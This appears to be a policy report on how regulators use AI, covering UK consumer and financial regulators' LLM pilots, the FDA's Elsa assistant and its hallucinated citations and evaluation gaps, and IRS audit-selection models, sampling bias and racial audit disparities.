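DRCF credits the CMA's investment in the agent with eight investigations and advisory letters to 100 other businesses. Lewis Silkin's *The UK's consumer law revolution starts here* (2025) lists the eight businesses under investigation, which include the ticket sites StubHub and Viagogo, the AA Driving School and the furniture retailer Wayfair. The CMA's own announcement attributes the cases to a review of businesses "alongside additional monitoring". According to SCL's *CMA issues final price transparency guidance and launches first investigations* (2025), the review covered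 more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors. The 108 businesses would be about a quarter of that number, but this isn't the agent's hit rate, because staff or the additional monitoring may have identified some of them.

According to Bird & Bird's *CMA launches major consumer enforcement drive focused on online pricing practices*, the CMA had not concluded that any of the eight businesses had broken the law when it opened the cases, so the cases don't show how accurate the agent is. They were also the CMA's first under new powers to decide such questions itself instead of going to court. The agent only helps choose targets, but because the CMA now also decides the cases, a business that disputes what the agent captured must first persuade the CMA.

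### Simulated customers and grounded search

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat customers, ran a short pilot using LLMs to audit websites for "sludge". Sludge is design that obstructs people, for instance by making a subscription hard to cancel. Staff ordinarily do these audits by clicking through a website as a customer would. In the FCA's pilot, LLMs played different kinds of customer and completed many audits quickly.

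The pilot's output was also consistent only after careful work on the instructions, the models sometimes misread webpages, and people still had to check the results. DRCF gives no figures for these problems, so it is impossible to tell whether the checking took up all the time saved. Sludge is also harder to test for with simulated customers than drip pricing, which can be measured as the difference between two prices, because sludge depends on how confusing a real person finds a page. An LLM playing a flustered pensioner may easily get through a menu that a real one could not. The FCA could test this by comparing the simulated customers with real ones on the same websites.

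Another DRCF member uses an LLM to work through internal forms and their attachments. To reduce hallucinations, the regulator uses retrieval-augmented generation, which grounds the LLM's answers in approved files. The regulator builds a secure index of these files. When an official asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the LLM's prompt. The LLM then answers from those passages instead of relying on what it learned in training.

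Grounding helps with invented sources, because an official can look up the passage. It helps less with omissions. If the search misses the one attachment where a firm admits a problem, the LLM never receives it and can produce a well-sourced answer that leaves the problem out. The DRCF says that grounding cannot eliminate inaccuracies.

Several of the regulators have built tests for such tools. Staff write questions and model answers, run the tool on the relevant documents, and score its output for accuracy, style and substance. The tool passes if it clears a set threshold. DRCF does not publish the thresholds or scores, and it says the tests work best where the requirements are easy to spell out. This limits their usefulness, because an official's judgement matters most where the requirements are hard to spell out.

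### Time saved and errors made

The evidence on other supervisors' tools has a similar gap. Fernández and colleagues draw on a catalogue of 390 supervisory tools. Of these, 304 involve AI, and about 61% of the AI tools are in use. One tool, from Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, looks for misleading environmental claims in bond documents and cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. An unnamed central bank uses an AI agent to sort the risks of the firms it oversees and suggest next steps, and this reduced a review from a week to less than a day. Fernández and colleagues say the agent can identify issues that manual checks might miss, but they don't say how often it does, or how often it misses issues that people would have caught.

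The ECB's example is easier to test. In Project Spectrum, which it runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), generative AI sorts product data from websites into categories, and a forecasting program uses the sorted data to estimate current inflation. Economists can measure the error in these estimates once the official inflation figures come out. However, this tool is used for monetary policy. Tools that supervisors use to find misconduct are harder to test because there is no published record of the misconduct that supervisors miss.

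The error rate of ATLAS, the SEC's tool for finding insider trading, is hard to measure. A trader it flags may just have been lucky, and an insider it misses may never be discovered. An error rate based only on the flagged traders the SEC goes on to investigate would leave out every insider the tool missed.

### Whether supervisors have to keep up

Fernández and colleagues argue that supervisors who adopt AI slowly will lose track of what the firms they oversee are doing. Their staff may not know enough to assess a bank's models. They may also notice trouble too late, because a bank that adjusts its positions in real time can look quite different from its periodic reports. The article recommends heavy investment in AI, data and skills. One of its co-authoring organisations, Digital Transformation Solutions, owns the platform that catalogues the 390 tools and so has a commercial interest in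 the subject, though this doesn't undermine the argument about periodic reports.

The objection is that by buying an LLM to keep up with its banks, a supervisor could take on the same problems it polices, including unreliable outputs and dependence on outside suppliers. In the Cambridge report, World Bank staff warn of over-reliance on automated outputs and lock-in to a few technology providers. Regulators have the same worries about the industry. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of them counted hallucinations and unreliable outputs among the top risks of AI in finance, and 43% named dependence on critical outside suppliers.

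South Korea's Financial Services Commission shares a model with the firms it supervises. Its platform for detecting phone scams trains this common model across about 130 financial institutions. Pooling their experience probably catches scams that no single bank would recognise. But a new kind of scam that gets past the model could get past all the institutions and the regulator's early-warning system.

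The case for supervisors keeping up with firms' technology is strongest for data and testing. A supervisor can demand daily figures from a bank, or run the bank's model on files with known faults, without letting an LLM judge any of the supervisor's own files. Project Noor, another BIS effort, is meant to give supervisors methods for examining how firms' models reach their results. Fernández and colleagues concede that supervisors don't need the same technology as firms, and that rules on governance and independent audits can help while supervisors are still developing their own skills. Speed also matters less for problems that develop slowly. If a bank lends badly for years, a supervisor that takes a week to read the loan files can still catch it.

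A supervisor that wants an LLM can avoid sharing a supplier by running its own model. South Korea's central bank does this with BOKI, which runs on a network cut off from the outside. Few others could do the same soon, given that nearly half the regulators in the Cambridge survey said they lacked the talent to adopt AI at all.

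## The FDA's AI assistant for drug and device review

The FDA has given Elsa, its LLM assistant, to all its employees, including the reviewers who evaluate new drugs and medical devices. Most financial supervisors, by contrast, have avoided using AI on licence applications.

### Where Elsa fits into a review

A drug company usually submits a protocol to the FDA long before it asks for approval. The protocol is the plan for a trial in people, and it sets out who will take the drug, at what dose, and what the doctors will measure. After the trials, the company files an application with the results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a draft label with instructions for doctors. Physicians, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists at the FDA each review their part, and inspectors may visit the factory. If the FDA approves the drug, the agency keeps collecting reports of adverse events,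 which are harms that patients suffer while taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused them.

Elsa can help at almost all of these stages. The uses the FDA listed at launch included reviewing protocols, summarizing adverse events, comparing labels and choosing high-priority inspection targets. Staff also use it to redact confidential details in documents before the agency releases them.

Some of these tasks are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can check a comparison of two labels by putting them side by side. To check a summary of 800 adverse event reports, she would have to know which reports mattered, which is what she was using Elsa to find out.

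Evidence about medical devices is also often scattered. Athni, in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, gives the example of a new surgical implant. The reviewer may need earlier submissions, the FDA's clearances of related devices, the main clinical trial and a database of adverse event reports. Traditionally, the reviewer would have searched several separate systems for them.

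### From a pilot to a platform

Marty Makary, a surgeon, became FDA commissioner in March 2025 and made AI an immediate priority. On 8 May the FDA announced that it had finished a pilot with scientific reviewers, and Makary told every part of the agency to start deploying AI at once (Dwyer, Shapiro and Cato, 2025, *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans*). The assistant, Elsa, went live on 2 June. Makary called the pilot very successful, but the press release for the launch contains no results from it.

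The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model trained on public data up to April 2024, according to *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (McKay, 2025). It had no information about later FDA guidance unless a user supplied it. Anthony Lee, who leads a union chapter covering 9,000 FDA workers, told McKay that few of them were using the tool yet and many had only just begun training.

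In December 2025 the FDA added AI agents for tasks including premarket reviews, inspections and "review validation", and it held a two-month contest for staff to build their own. An agent that validates a review will probably miss some of the errors missed in the writing if it runs on the same model that helped write the review.

The lawyer Marc Wagner notes in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* that the model behind Elsa changed in March 2026. According to Athni, the FDA switched from Claude to Google's Gemini. Different models make somewhat different mistakes, so earlier tests of Elsa no longer described the tool staff were using, and reviewers who had learned where the old model went wrong had to learn the new model's mistakes.

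Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, along with a data platform called HALO. The FDA (2026) said HALO brings together more than 40 separate systems for applications and other submissions, and that the agency had begun connecting Elsa to them. Until then, staff had uploaded documents to each chat by hand. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, expected Elsa to become the main way to access the FDA's data.

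HALO may matter more than any new feature of the chatbot. Reviewers who upload ten documents know which ten Elsa has, but if they ask Elsa to search the agency's files, they may never learn that it missed an old safety report. The FDA describes Elsa as voluntary, but reviewers will find it harder to decline if it becomes the normal way to find a file.

The number of AI uses the FDA reports also rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Like the government-wide counts, this one doesn't measure how much judgement the agency delegates.

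### Where the FDA's figures come from

The best-known claim about Elsa, that it turns days of work into minutes, seems to come from very few people. In the pilot announcement, Jinzhong Liu, an official in the FDA's drug centre, said he could do in minutes "scientific review tasks" that used to take three days. In a video for the June launch, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, Makary said one reviewer had told him that two to three days of work now took six minutes. He may have meant Liu. By 2026, Marc Wagner was writing that "reviews" which once took days could take six minutes, and the title of his article made the same claim about a company's whole submission.

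The original remark may well be true of a particular task, such as finding every mention of a side effect in a long file. But it can't be true of a whole review if another of the agency's estimates is right. FDA officials said in May 2026 that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed, according to Turow. Even if Elsa eliminated that work, a review would still take about half as long as before.

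The agency's usage figures are hard to compare. In June 2025, Walsh said that about 6,000 employees used Elsa each week, which would be roughly a third of a staff of 18,000. In December the FDA, citing internal data, put voluntary use at more than 70% of staff. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90% of reviewers were using AI tools. Use may have grown quickly, but the first figure counts weekly users, the second may include people who tried Elsa once, and the third covers only reviewers and counts their use of any AI tool.

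These figures don't measure how well the tool works. In mid-2025 Makary said that most staff were using it to organise material, for example to find studies and summarise meetings. Some employees told the news site STAT that the tool struggled with simple tasks and saved them little time, according to BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*.

A third claim is that AI-assisted redaction is 98% accurate. Turow, who heard this from officials at a conference in May 2026, doesn't say what they counted. That matters a lot because most of a typical document is not secret. If a file has 1,000 passages and 20 contain trade secrets, a tool that redacted nothing would be right about 980 of them, or 98%, while releasing every secret. The FDA's tool is presumably much better than that, but it would be more useful to have separate figures for the share of secrets it misses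 and the share of harmless passages it hides. Missing a secret is the worse error for a company because the agency can't take back a published formula.

The FDA did not explain how it arrived at the claims about time or use in its releases. The releases are good evidence of what the agency's leaders wanted and when they acted, but weak evidence of how well Elsa works, because the people who made the claims had also set the deadlines.

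### Invented studies and how to catch them

On 23 July 2025, CNN (2025) reported that three FDA employees had found Elsa generating references to studies that do not exist. According to Gizmodo, CNN spoke to six current and former employees, three of whom said Elsa was helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* repeats one employee's warning that anything staff don't have time to double-check is unreliable.

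Makary told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Walsh, however, acknowledged that Elsa has the same problem as other LLMs, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*.

An FDA reviewer gave a similar account in NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*. The reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies when the letters cited FDA guidance, because it made up guidance documents. One looked real enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department replied that LLMs "inherently hallucinate", and that the agency had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

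These accounts establish that Elsa invented sources, especially since officials conceded the general problem, but they don't establish how often. They come from a handful of people who chose to talk to reporters, at an agency where recent layoffs had left many staff angry. But several of them also praised the tool, which makes it less likely that they were simply retaliating against the agency. The version of Elsa they described had a different underlying model and no HALO, so today's error rate could be much lower.

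An invented study is the easiest error to catch because the reviewer can look for the title in a database of medical papers or in the company's application. If she can't find it, she still has to rule out a misspelt title or an unpublished report. Similar checks on the invented guidance wasted several people's time.

A misread study takes longer to catch because the reference is real. The reviewer has to open the paper, find the result and check that the summary has the right patients, dose and outcome. For example, Elsa might correctly report that 2% of 600 patients on a drug had liver damage and cite the right paper, but omit that all 12 cases were among the 200 patients on the highest dose, a rate of 6% in that group. The reader would then miss the fact that matters most for the label.

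To find a study that the summary leaves out, the reviewer has to search the file herself or already know what should be in it.

Checking a summary with 40 references would take nearly seven hours if each reference took ten minutes. That could still be an improvement on three days, but it is much longer than six minutes.

The FDA says that its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" in Elsa. This is feasible for a label comparison, because checking takes less time than doing the work from scratch. But checking all the inputs for a long application would mean reading the file, and a reviewer can't follow how an LLM arrived at a sentence the way she could follow a statistician's calculation. So where Elsa saves days on a long file, probably no one has verified everything.

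### Why retrieval helps but doesn't solve this

Walsh told an industry meeting in June 2025 that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff use it on documents, because the system forces it to give citations. He later clarified that Elsa could hallucinate like any other LLM if staff used it without a document library (RAPS, *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*, 2025).

He was describing retrieval, in which the model draws on a set of approved files. One British regulator uses the same method for its internal forms. Retrieval lowers the error rate because the model's input includes the text. A program can also reject any citation to a document outside the library, which should stop most invented references. But the LLM still writes the summary, so it can cite a real passage for a claim the passage doesn't support, or leave out the dose groups in the liver example.

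Employees told CNN that Elsa couldn't reach many of the documents they needed, so in the summer of 2025 many staff may not have been able to use it in this safer way for their main work. HALO should help with document access.

Adam Rodman, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told BioSpace that retrieval might reduce errors in complex tasks while making the remaining ones harder to spot. As a hypothetical example, suppose an LLM without retrieval makes ten errors in 100 statements, and a reviewer catches nine because they are mostly references that don't exist. With retrieval, it makes three errors, all plausible misreadings with real citations, and the reviewer catches two. One error gets through either way, so a lower error rate in the tool need not mean fewer errors in the finished review.

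Retrieval also doesn't assess the quality of the evidence. According to Turow, Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, said at the May 2026 conference that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing how well any of the studies were done. If the 100 papers all relied on one flawed method and the three used a better one, a toxicologist might side with the three. The tools can also give different answers to the same question, so two reviewers who ask it may start from different evidence.

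### One-day inspections

The FDA also uses AI to decide which sites need only a light inspection. On 6 May 2026, Makary announced a pilot of one-day visits to sites "that our AI is identifying as low risk" (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings*, 2026). Inspectors can stay longer if they find a safety problem. The pilot covers both American and overseas sites (Richardson and Snow, *One Day at a Time*, 2026).

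It isn't clear what kind of AI this is. The FDA says the selection criteria include product type, past inspection results and how a site operates. A scoring formula like the one the IRS introduced in the 1970s could use all of these. The law firm King & Spalding points to Elsa, which the FDA had earlier promoted as a way to find high-priority targets.

Inspectors had completed about 46 visits by late April 2026. They found most sites compliant but extended some visits past one day because they had found significant problems, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA announces one-day inspection pilot for low-risk facilities*. Any "low risk" label will sometimes be wrong, as it was for these problem sites. The high pass rate could mean that the AI chooses sites well or that one day is too short to find problems. Sending a full inspection team to a random sample of the sites that passed would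 help show which explanation is right.

Pharma Now reports that the FDA is developing measures for the pilot, including the share of visits that inspectors extend. That share falls when the AI improves, but also when inspectors look less closely. The FDA also plans to use data from the visits to improve its risk models. If inspectors miss a fault during a short visit, the models may underestimate the site's risk.

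Whether the pilot weakens oversight depends mostly on what would have happened without it. Makary argued that shorter visits let the FDA make more of them. A factory that would otherwise have gone unvisited for years gets at least one day of attention, but one that was due for a full inspection gets less than before.

People still run the inspections. Musser said that an inspection driven entirely by AI remained theoretical, and other officials said that inspectors couldn't yet rely on AI in real time on site.

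### What drug companies worry about

Sponsors, the companies that file applications, worry most about keeping their information secret. FDA staff may not use one sponsor's application to help them review another's. The agency usually replies that Elsa does not train on companies' submissions. This addresses only part of the problem, because a system can retrieve a rival's document and use it in an answer without having trained on it. Turow warns that HALO may also remove a separation that existed only because the old systems were clumsy.

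FDA officials say that HALO keeps each centre's data apart, but this wouldn't separate two companies with competing heart drugs, because both would normally file with the same centre. A better safeguard is the audit trail that the FDA says it keeps of which sources the AI draws on. If someone checked it, the agency could find out afterwards that Elsa had used the wrong file. Separation was imperfect before AI too, because human reviewers can't forget one company's application when they open the next.

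Sponsors also can't easily tell when AI has shaped a letter from the agency. FDA officials had said publicly that they did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but Turow reports that officials at the May 2026 conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters and untitled letters about drug advertising. A warning letter tells a company that the FDA believes it has broken the law, and an untitled letter does the same for less serious matters. Michael Hinckle, a lawyer who represents drug companies, told McKay that a client could spend a lot of time and money on an issue the software had made up.

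Lawyers have an interest in presenting all this as a problem, since they sell advice about it, but the gap between the FDA's public statements and its officials' account is worrying regardless of who points it out. A company can contest a false claim in a letter it receives without knowing where the claim came from, but will find it much harder to contest an omission, such as a favourable study that never reached the reviewer because Elsa's search missed it.

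Marc Wagner expects AI use to come up in appeals, requests for a supervisor's review and formal dispute resolution. Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told BioSpace that the FDA normally produces the record behind a decision when a company challenges it in court. He said AI could make it impossible to reconstruct how the agency decided. Saving the prompts, the retrieved passages and the reviewer's corrections would help, but wouldn't explain why the model produced a given answer.

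### Who is left to check

The people who built the programme left within a year of its launch. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Bilodeau reported in July that Walsh and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, had also left. Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, told her it was unclear who was now in charge of AI across the agency.

Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who followed Makary, said that AI remained a top priority. The White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post in November (Lupkin, 2026, *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*). At the end of that month, Kennedy named Sara Brenner to replace Diamantas, who had resigned effective 4 December (BioSpace, *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*). The agency's position on AI has changed less than its leadership. Officials said in May that AI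 was not making regulatory decisions, though they wouldn't rule it out for the future. In November, the FDA was still presenting its tools as help for employees.

The FDA has fewer employees who can check Elsa's work than it used to. It had lost 4,550 staff by April 2026, according to government figures in IBTimes UK's *Trump's FDA Pick Heidi Overton Collapses Before Senate Vote*. About 18,000 remained in November, so the agency had lost roughly one in five. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the agency as still short of staff that month.

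Athni warns that sudden cuts could leave too few people to verify Elsa's output, and that reviewers who rely on it may lose the skill to judge the evidence themselves. The numbers already make the first risk plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether FDA reviewers are losing that skill. There is also no evidence that the FDA could no longer manage without Elsa. If the 70% figure is right, about 30% of its staff were working without it in December 2025.

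### What a proper evaluation would measure

The FDA's REN Bench tool automatically tests LLM outputs against the agency's own datasets. Tests like this can show whether a new model is worse than the old one, which would have been useful in March 2026. They don't show whether reviewers reach better conclusions with Elsa than without it. To find that out, Rodman recommends methodically comparing the tool's decisions with people's.

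The agency could test Elsa on old applications. It could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without Elsa on files they had never seen, then compare how long they took, including time spent on checking, and how many serious problems they found. Some files should concern drugs that turned out to have dangers a careful reader could have found in the original data. The evaluators could also plant errors in Elsa's summaries and count how many the reviewers caught, with separate totals for invented facts, misreadings and omissions.

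The test would have to be fairly large. If Elsa leaves a serious finding out of one summary in 100, a reviewer who carefully checks 50 summaries has a 60% chance of seeing no such omissions, and she would then report in good faith that the tool works well. She would have to check about 300 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission.

The FDA would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the underlying model or how Elsa searches for documents. It could publish the error rates without revealing any company's data. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told BioSpace that the FDA should be open about how it evaluates its internal tools, since it is the leading authority on evaluating other people's medical AI.

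## Tax authorities' audit selection models

Tax authorities can test their AI more easily than the FDA can test Elsa, because an audit usually shows whether a return was wrong. But they find this out only for the returns they audit, and they increasingly use models to choose those returns.

### From a score to an audit

The IRS built DIF, its original scoring formula, by comparing returns that audits had changed a lot with returns that audits had barely changed. Many newer models are built similarly, but nobody has to pick the relevant lines of the form by hand. Developers give a program past returns and their audit results. The program finds combinations of entries that tend to go with errors, such as large travel costs on a return with little business income, and the resulting model scores unaudited returns.

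According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the IRS's use of AI, an official usually looks at the model's score or recommendation and then decides whether to open an audit or investigation. The models therefore support the official's decision, but GAO found two exceptions in fraud detection. One system decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft. Another holds back suspicious refunds, and an employee reviews the case only afterwards, when a family that needed the money for rent has already gone without it.

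The IRS has also trained models on current returns instead of past audit results, according to Accounting Today. Without audit results, a model can learn which returns are unusual but not which are wrong. Someone who sold a house, changed jobs and had twins in the same year may file an unusual return that is correct. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) therefore recommends using audit results to monitor and improve the models. This is reasonable, but a model can also learn false patterns from audit results.

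### How past audits mislead a model

Suppose a tax authority oversees two groups of 10,000 taxpayers, and 10% of the returns in each group contain an error. The authority randomly selects 500 returns from the first group and 100 from the second for audit. It finds 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, and the other 1,940 are missing from its records.

Suppose its developers train a model on these raw counts, treating every unaudited return as correct. In their data, the first group has 50 errors in 10,000 returns (0.5%) and the second has 10 in 10,000 (0.1%). The model rates the first group five times as risky only because more of its returns were audited, even though the two groups are equally honest.

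If the authority then divides next year's 600 audits in proportion to these ratings, it will again audit 500 returns in the first group and 100 in the second, and find about 50 and 10 errors. These results will seem to confirm the model. If it instead sends all 600 audits to the first group, it will find about 60 errors there, and the new data will show none of the second group's 1,000 wrong returns.

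Dividing the errors by the number of audits instead of the number of taxpayers fixes the problem in this example, giving 10% for both groups. This works only because the authority picked returns at random within each group, whereas real authorities target returns that look suspicious. If all 100 audits in the second group went to people with an implausible deduction, 40 of those returns might contain errors, but that 40% could not be used to estimate the error rate among the other 9,900 returns.

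TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* warns that AI can amplify existing biases when developers build it with biased data. The example is a little more worrying because each audit result in it is correct.

### What random audits correct

If the authority instead draws 600 returns at random from all 20,000, it will audit about 300 from each group and find about 30 errors in each. A model trained on these results should rate the two groups as about equally risky. However, with 300 audits and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate will usually fall between 7% and 13%, so the authority could easily miss a modest difference between the groups.

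Random audits are also unpopular, for understandable reasons. About 540 of the 600 people in this example would have to produce receipts for a return that was correct. An authority can reduce this burden by auditing suspicious returns more often than others, as long as it gives every return some chance of selection and records what that chance was. It then counts each error it finds as standing for several others:

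$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The sum covers the audited returns, $y_i$ is 1 if the audit finds an error and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the return was picked for audit. Suppose 1,000 returns in the second group have the implausible deduction and 9,000 don't. The authority audits one in ten of the suspicious returns and finds 40 errors in 100 audits. It audits one in a hundred of the rest and finds 6 errors in 90 audits. Each error in a suspicious return counts ten times and each error in the rest counts a hundred times, so the estimate is 400 + 600 = 1,000 errors, or 10% of the group. Without the weights, the estimate would be 46 errors in 190 audits, or 24%.

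The method fails if some returns have no chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for returns that nobody audits. Most returns below DIF's national cutoff were in this position. The method also counts only errors that auditors detect, so if auditors look harder at returns with high scores, those returns will still seem riskier than they are.

The IRS does research audits through its National Research Program, mainly to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax the IRS collects. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes gives an estimate of $688 billion for 2021, of which 79% came from people reporting too little.

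The IRS has also tried using AI to choose the research audits themselves. In June 2024, GAO found that the agency had not finished documenting the models behind this pilot, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. MeriTalk reports that the gaps included key components and technical specifications. The documentation matters because analysts can't weight the audit results correctly without knowing how likely the model was to pick each return. If the IRS loses that information, it can no longer use the research audits to correct its other models.

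GAO found that two other parts of the IRS were using an AI tool built to select research audits to choose risk-based audits. GAO wanted the IRS to list these as separate uses, because a tool can have different risks when applied to different taxpayers. The IRS disagreed, saying all the uses had a similar goal.

### Audit rates for Black taxpayers

The Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits included nationality, whereas the IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race or use it in its selection systems. Even so, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues analyzed about 148 million returns for 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

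Since nobody had recorded these taxpayers' race, Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each one was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Roughly, the method starts with the share of people with a given surname who are Black, then adjusts it for first name and neighbourhood. For example, if half the people with a surname are Black, the odds start at 1 to 1. If the person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are three times as likely as others to live in that neighbourhood, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

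These probabilities can bias the comparison. One method counts a taxpayer with a 50% chance of being Black as half a member of each group, which blurs the groups together and tends to understate a gap. Elzayn and colleagues also used a second method, which estimates how quickly the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black and tends to overstate the gap in this setting. They checked the conditions for this using North Carolina voter records, in which people had reported their own race. The first method produced the lower end of the range, a nearly threefold gap, and the second produced the upper end.

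A large part of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low-paid workers. The IRS mostly audits these claims by letter, which is cheap. If Black claimants owed more unreported tax, that could in principle justify a higher audit rate, so Elzayn and colleagues used results from random audits to test different selection models.

Which returns a model selects for audit depends on what the tax authority sets it to maximise. Suppose one return has an 80% chance of being wrong by $500, and another has a 20% chance of being wrong by $10,000. An agency that wants few fruitless audits will pick the first, while one that wants the most money will pick the second, because it can expect to recover $2,000 rather than $400. Both aims sound sensible, and a manager might not see the choice between them as a policy question.

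When Elzayn and colleagues used the model to find the most unreported tax, it did not select Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) at a higher rate than other claimants. The rate for Black claimants tended to rise when the researchers used the model to avoid audits that result in no change, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unreported tax. It also tended to rise when the researchers limited how many complicated EITC returns the model could select. These returns take longer to audit, so an understaffed agency has a reason to avoid them.

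This is strong evidence that the gap was large and that the choice of aim could produce much of it. It doesn't show that anyone at the IRS intended to single out Black taxpayers. The data is from 2014, so the size of the gap today could be quite different.

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel told the Senate that the agency's early work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce letter audits of the earned income tax credit (EITC) and some other credits, and would test changes to how it selected EITC returns. Fewer EITC audits should shrink the overall racial gap in audit rates, since much of it came from them, but would not by themselves change which EITC claimants are selected for the remaining audits.

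GAO reported in April 2024 that the IRS could still do more to make its selection of such returns fair. That report was one of three on audit selection and the tax gap in which GAO made a total of 16 recommendations. The IRS had implemented two of them by December 2025.

### How many AI uses the IRS has

Reviews and press reports give several totals for the IRS's uses of AI, and these have different dates and cover different things:

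| Date | Uses | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 10 | The IRS's first public list |
| December 2024 | 107 | The IRS's internal list; the public one had 49 |
| June 2025 | 126 | Active uses on the IRS's internal list |
| December 2025 | 225 | The IRS's inventory |
| January 2026 | 129 | The public list for the whole Treasury, of which the IRS had 61 |

GAO reported the first three counts. The fourth comes from TIGTA's September 2026 review, as reported by ExecutiveGov (2026), and the last from FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The figure of 129 causes the most confusion, because FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026) later gave it as the IRS's own total, apparently in a mix-up with the Treasury's list. Agencies can leave sensitive uses and some research off the public list, so the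 smaller public count in January doesn't mean the IRS had dropped anything.

The growth from 10 to 126 uses also overstates how fast the IRS adopted AI. GAO found that the agency had started 84 of the 126 since June 2022, so 42 already existed by then. By that measure, use roughly tripled in three years instead of growing more than twelvefold. Even that estimate may be too high, because the 42 don't include any older tools the IRS had since retired.

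The number of listed AI uses later rose from 126 to 225 in six months. In August 2025, the IRS asked every part of the agency to update its entries, and the Treasury's chief information officer told IT staff to start using approved AI tools immediately. The update would add old uses to the list and the instruction to IT staff would create new ones, but the totals don't show how much of the increase came from each.

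### Missing entries and missing records

The June 2025 list still omitted some uses. ID.me, a contractor, used AI to verify taxpayers' identities, partly through biometric technology, and the IRS officials responsible told GAO they hadn't known that AI was involved. The list also omitted tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases. Procurement officials had tried some keyword searches but, as of May 2025, had not reviewed all the agency's existing contracts for AI. The IRS had software, included on the AI list, that could help with this review.

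GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Two parts of the IRS had also each built AI to find audit issues on the same tax form. Officials responsible for the newer tool said they might have saved the effort if they had known about the other one sooner. These findings suggest that the IRS would struggle to answer the same questions about its own AI that it might want to ask an accounting firm, such as which tools are in use and what they are for.

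TIGTA's September 2026 review looked more closely at five AI systems that help the IRS select its workload, all of which carried the federal high-impact label. Money reports that IRS policy now applies this label even to AI that "informs or influences" whether someone faces an audit. IRS policy also lets reviewers overrule an official who claims a system isn't high-impact.

According to ExecutiveGov's account of the review, two of the five systems had no documented impact assessment, which a federal memo had required by April 2026. The IRS had completed assessments for the other three under older guidance. Four of the five had no record of data testing. All five drew on a data warehouse whose internal web page advised against using it in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

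IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data, and FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* describes the problem as one of documentation. Without records, nobody outside the team can verify this, and perhaps nobody inside can either if the data scientist who did the check has left. The missing records don't show that the models work badly, and five systems are too few to support a percentage for the whole inventory. The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendations, promised to complete the assessments by November 2026 and said it had introduced standard data checks in July.

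GAO reports that the research unit behind much of the IRS's AI lost 63 people who worked on AI full- or part-time, about 10% of the unit's staff, between January and May 2025. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, and stopped checking the quality of entries in the AI inventory. In March 2025 the IRS also suspended central reviews of new AI uses, citing changes in federal guidance. It restored them for high-impact uses in February 2026.

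Taxpayers can do little of this checking themselves. TXCPA's *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026) explains that the IRS keeps its descriptions general to avoid showing would-be cheats what triggers an audit. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public dependent on bodies such as GAO and TIGTA, which can see the internal records. They found real problems and got the IRS to agree to fix them, though the IRS has often been slow to act on earlier GAO recommendations it agreed with.

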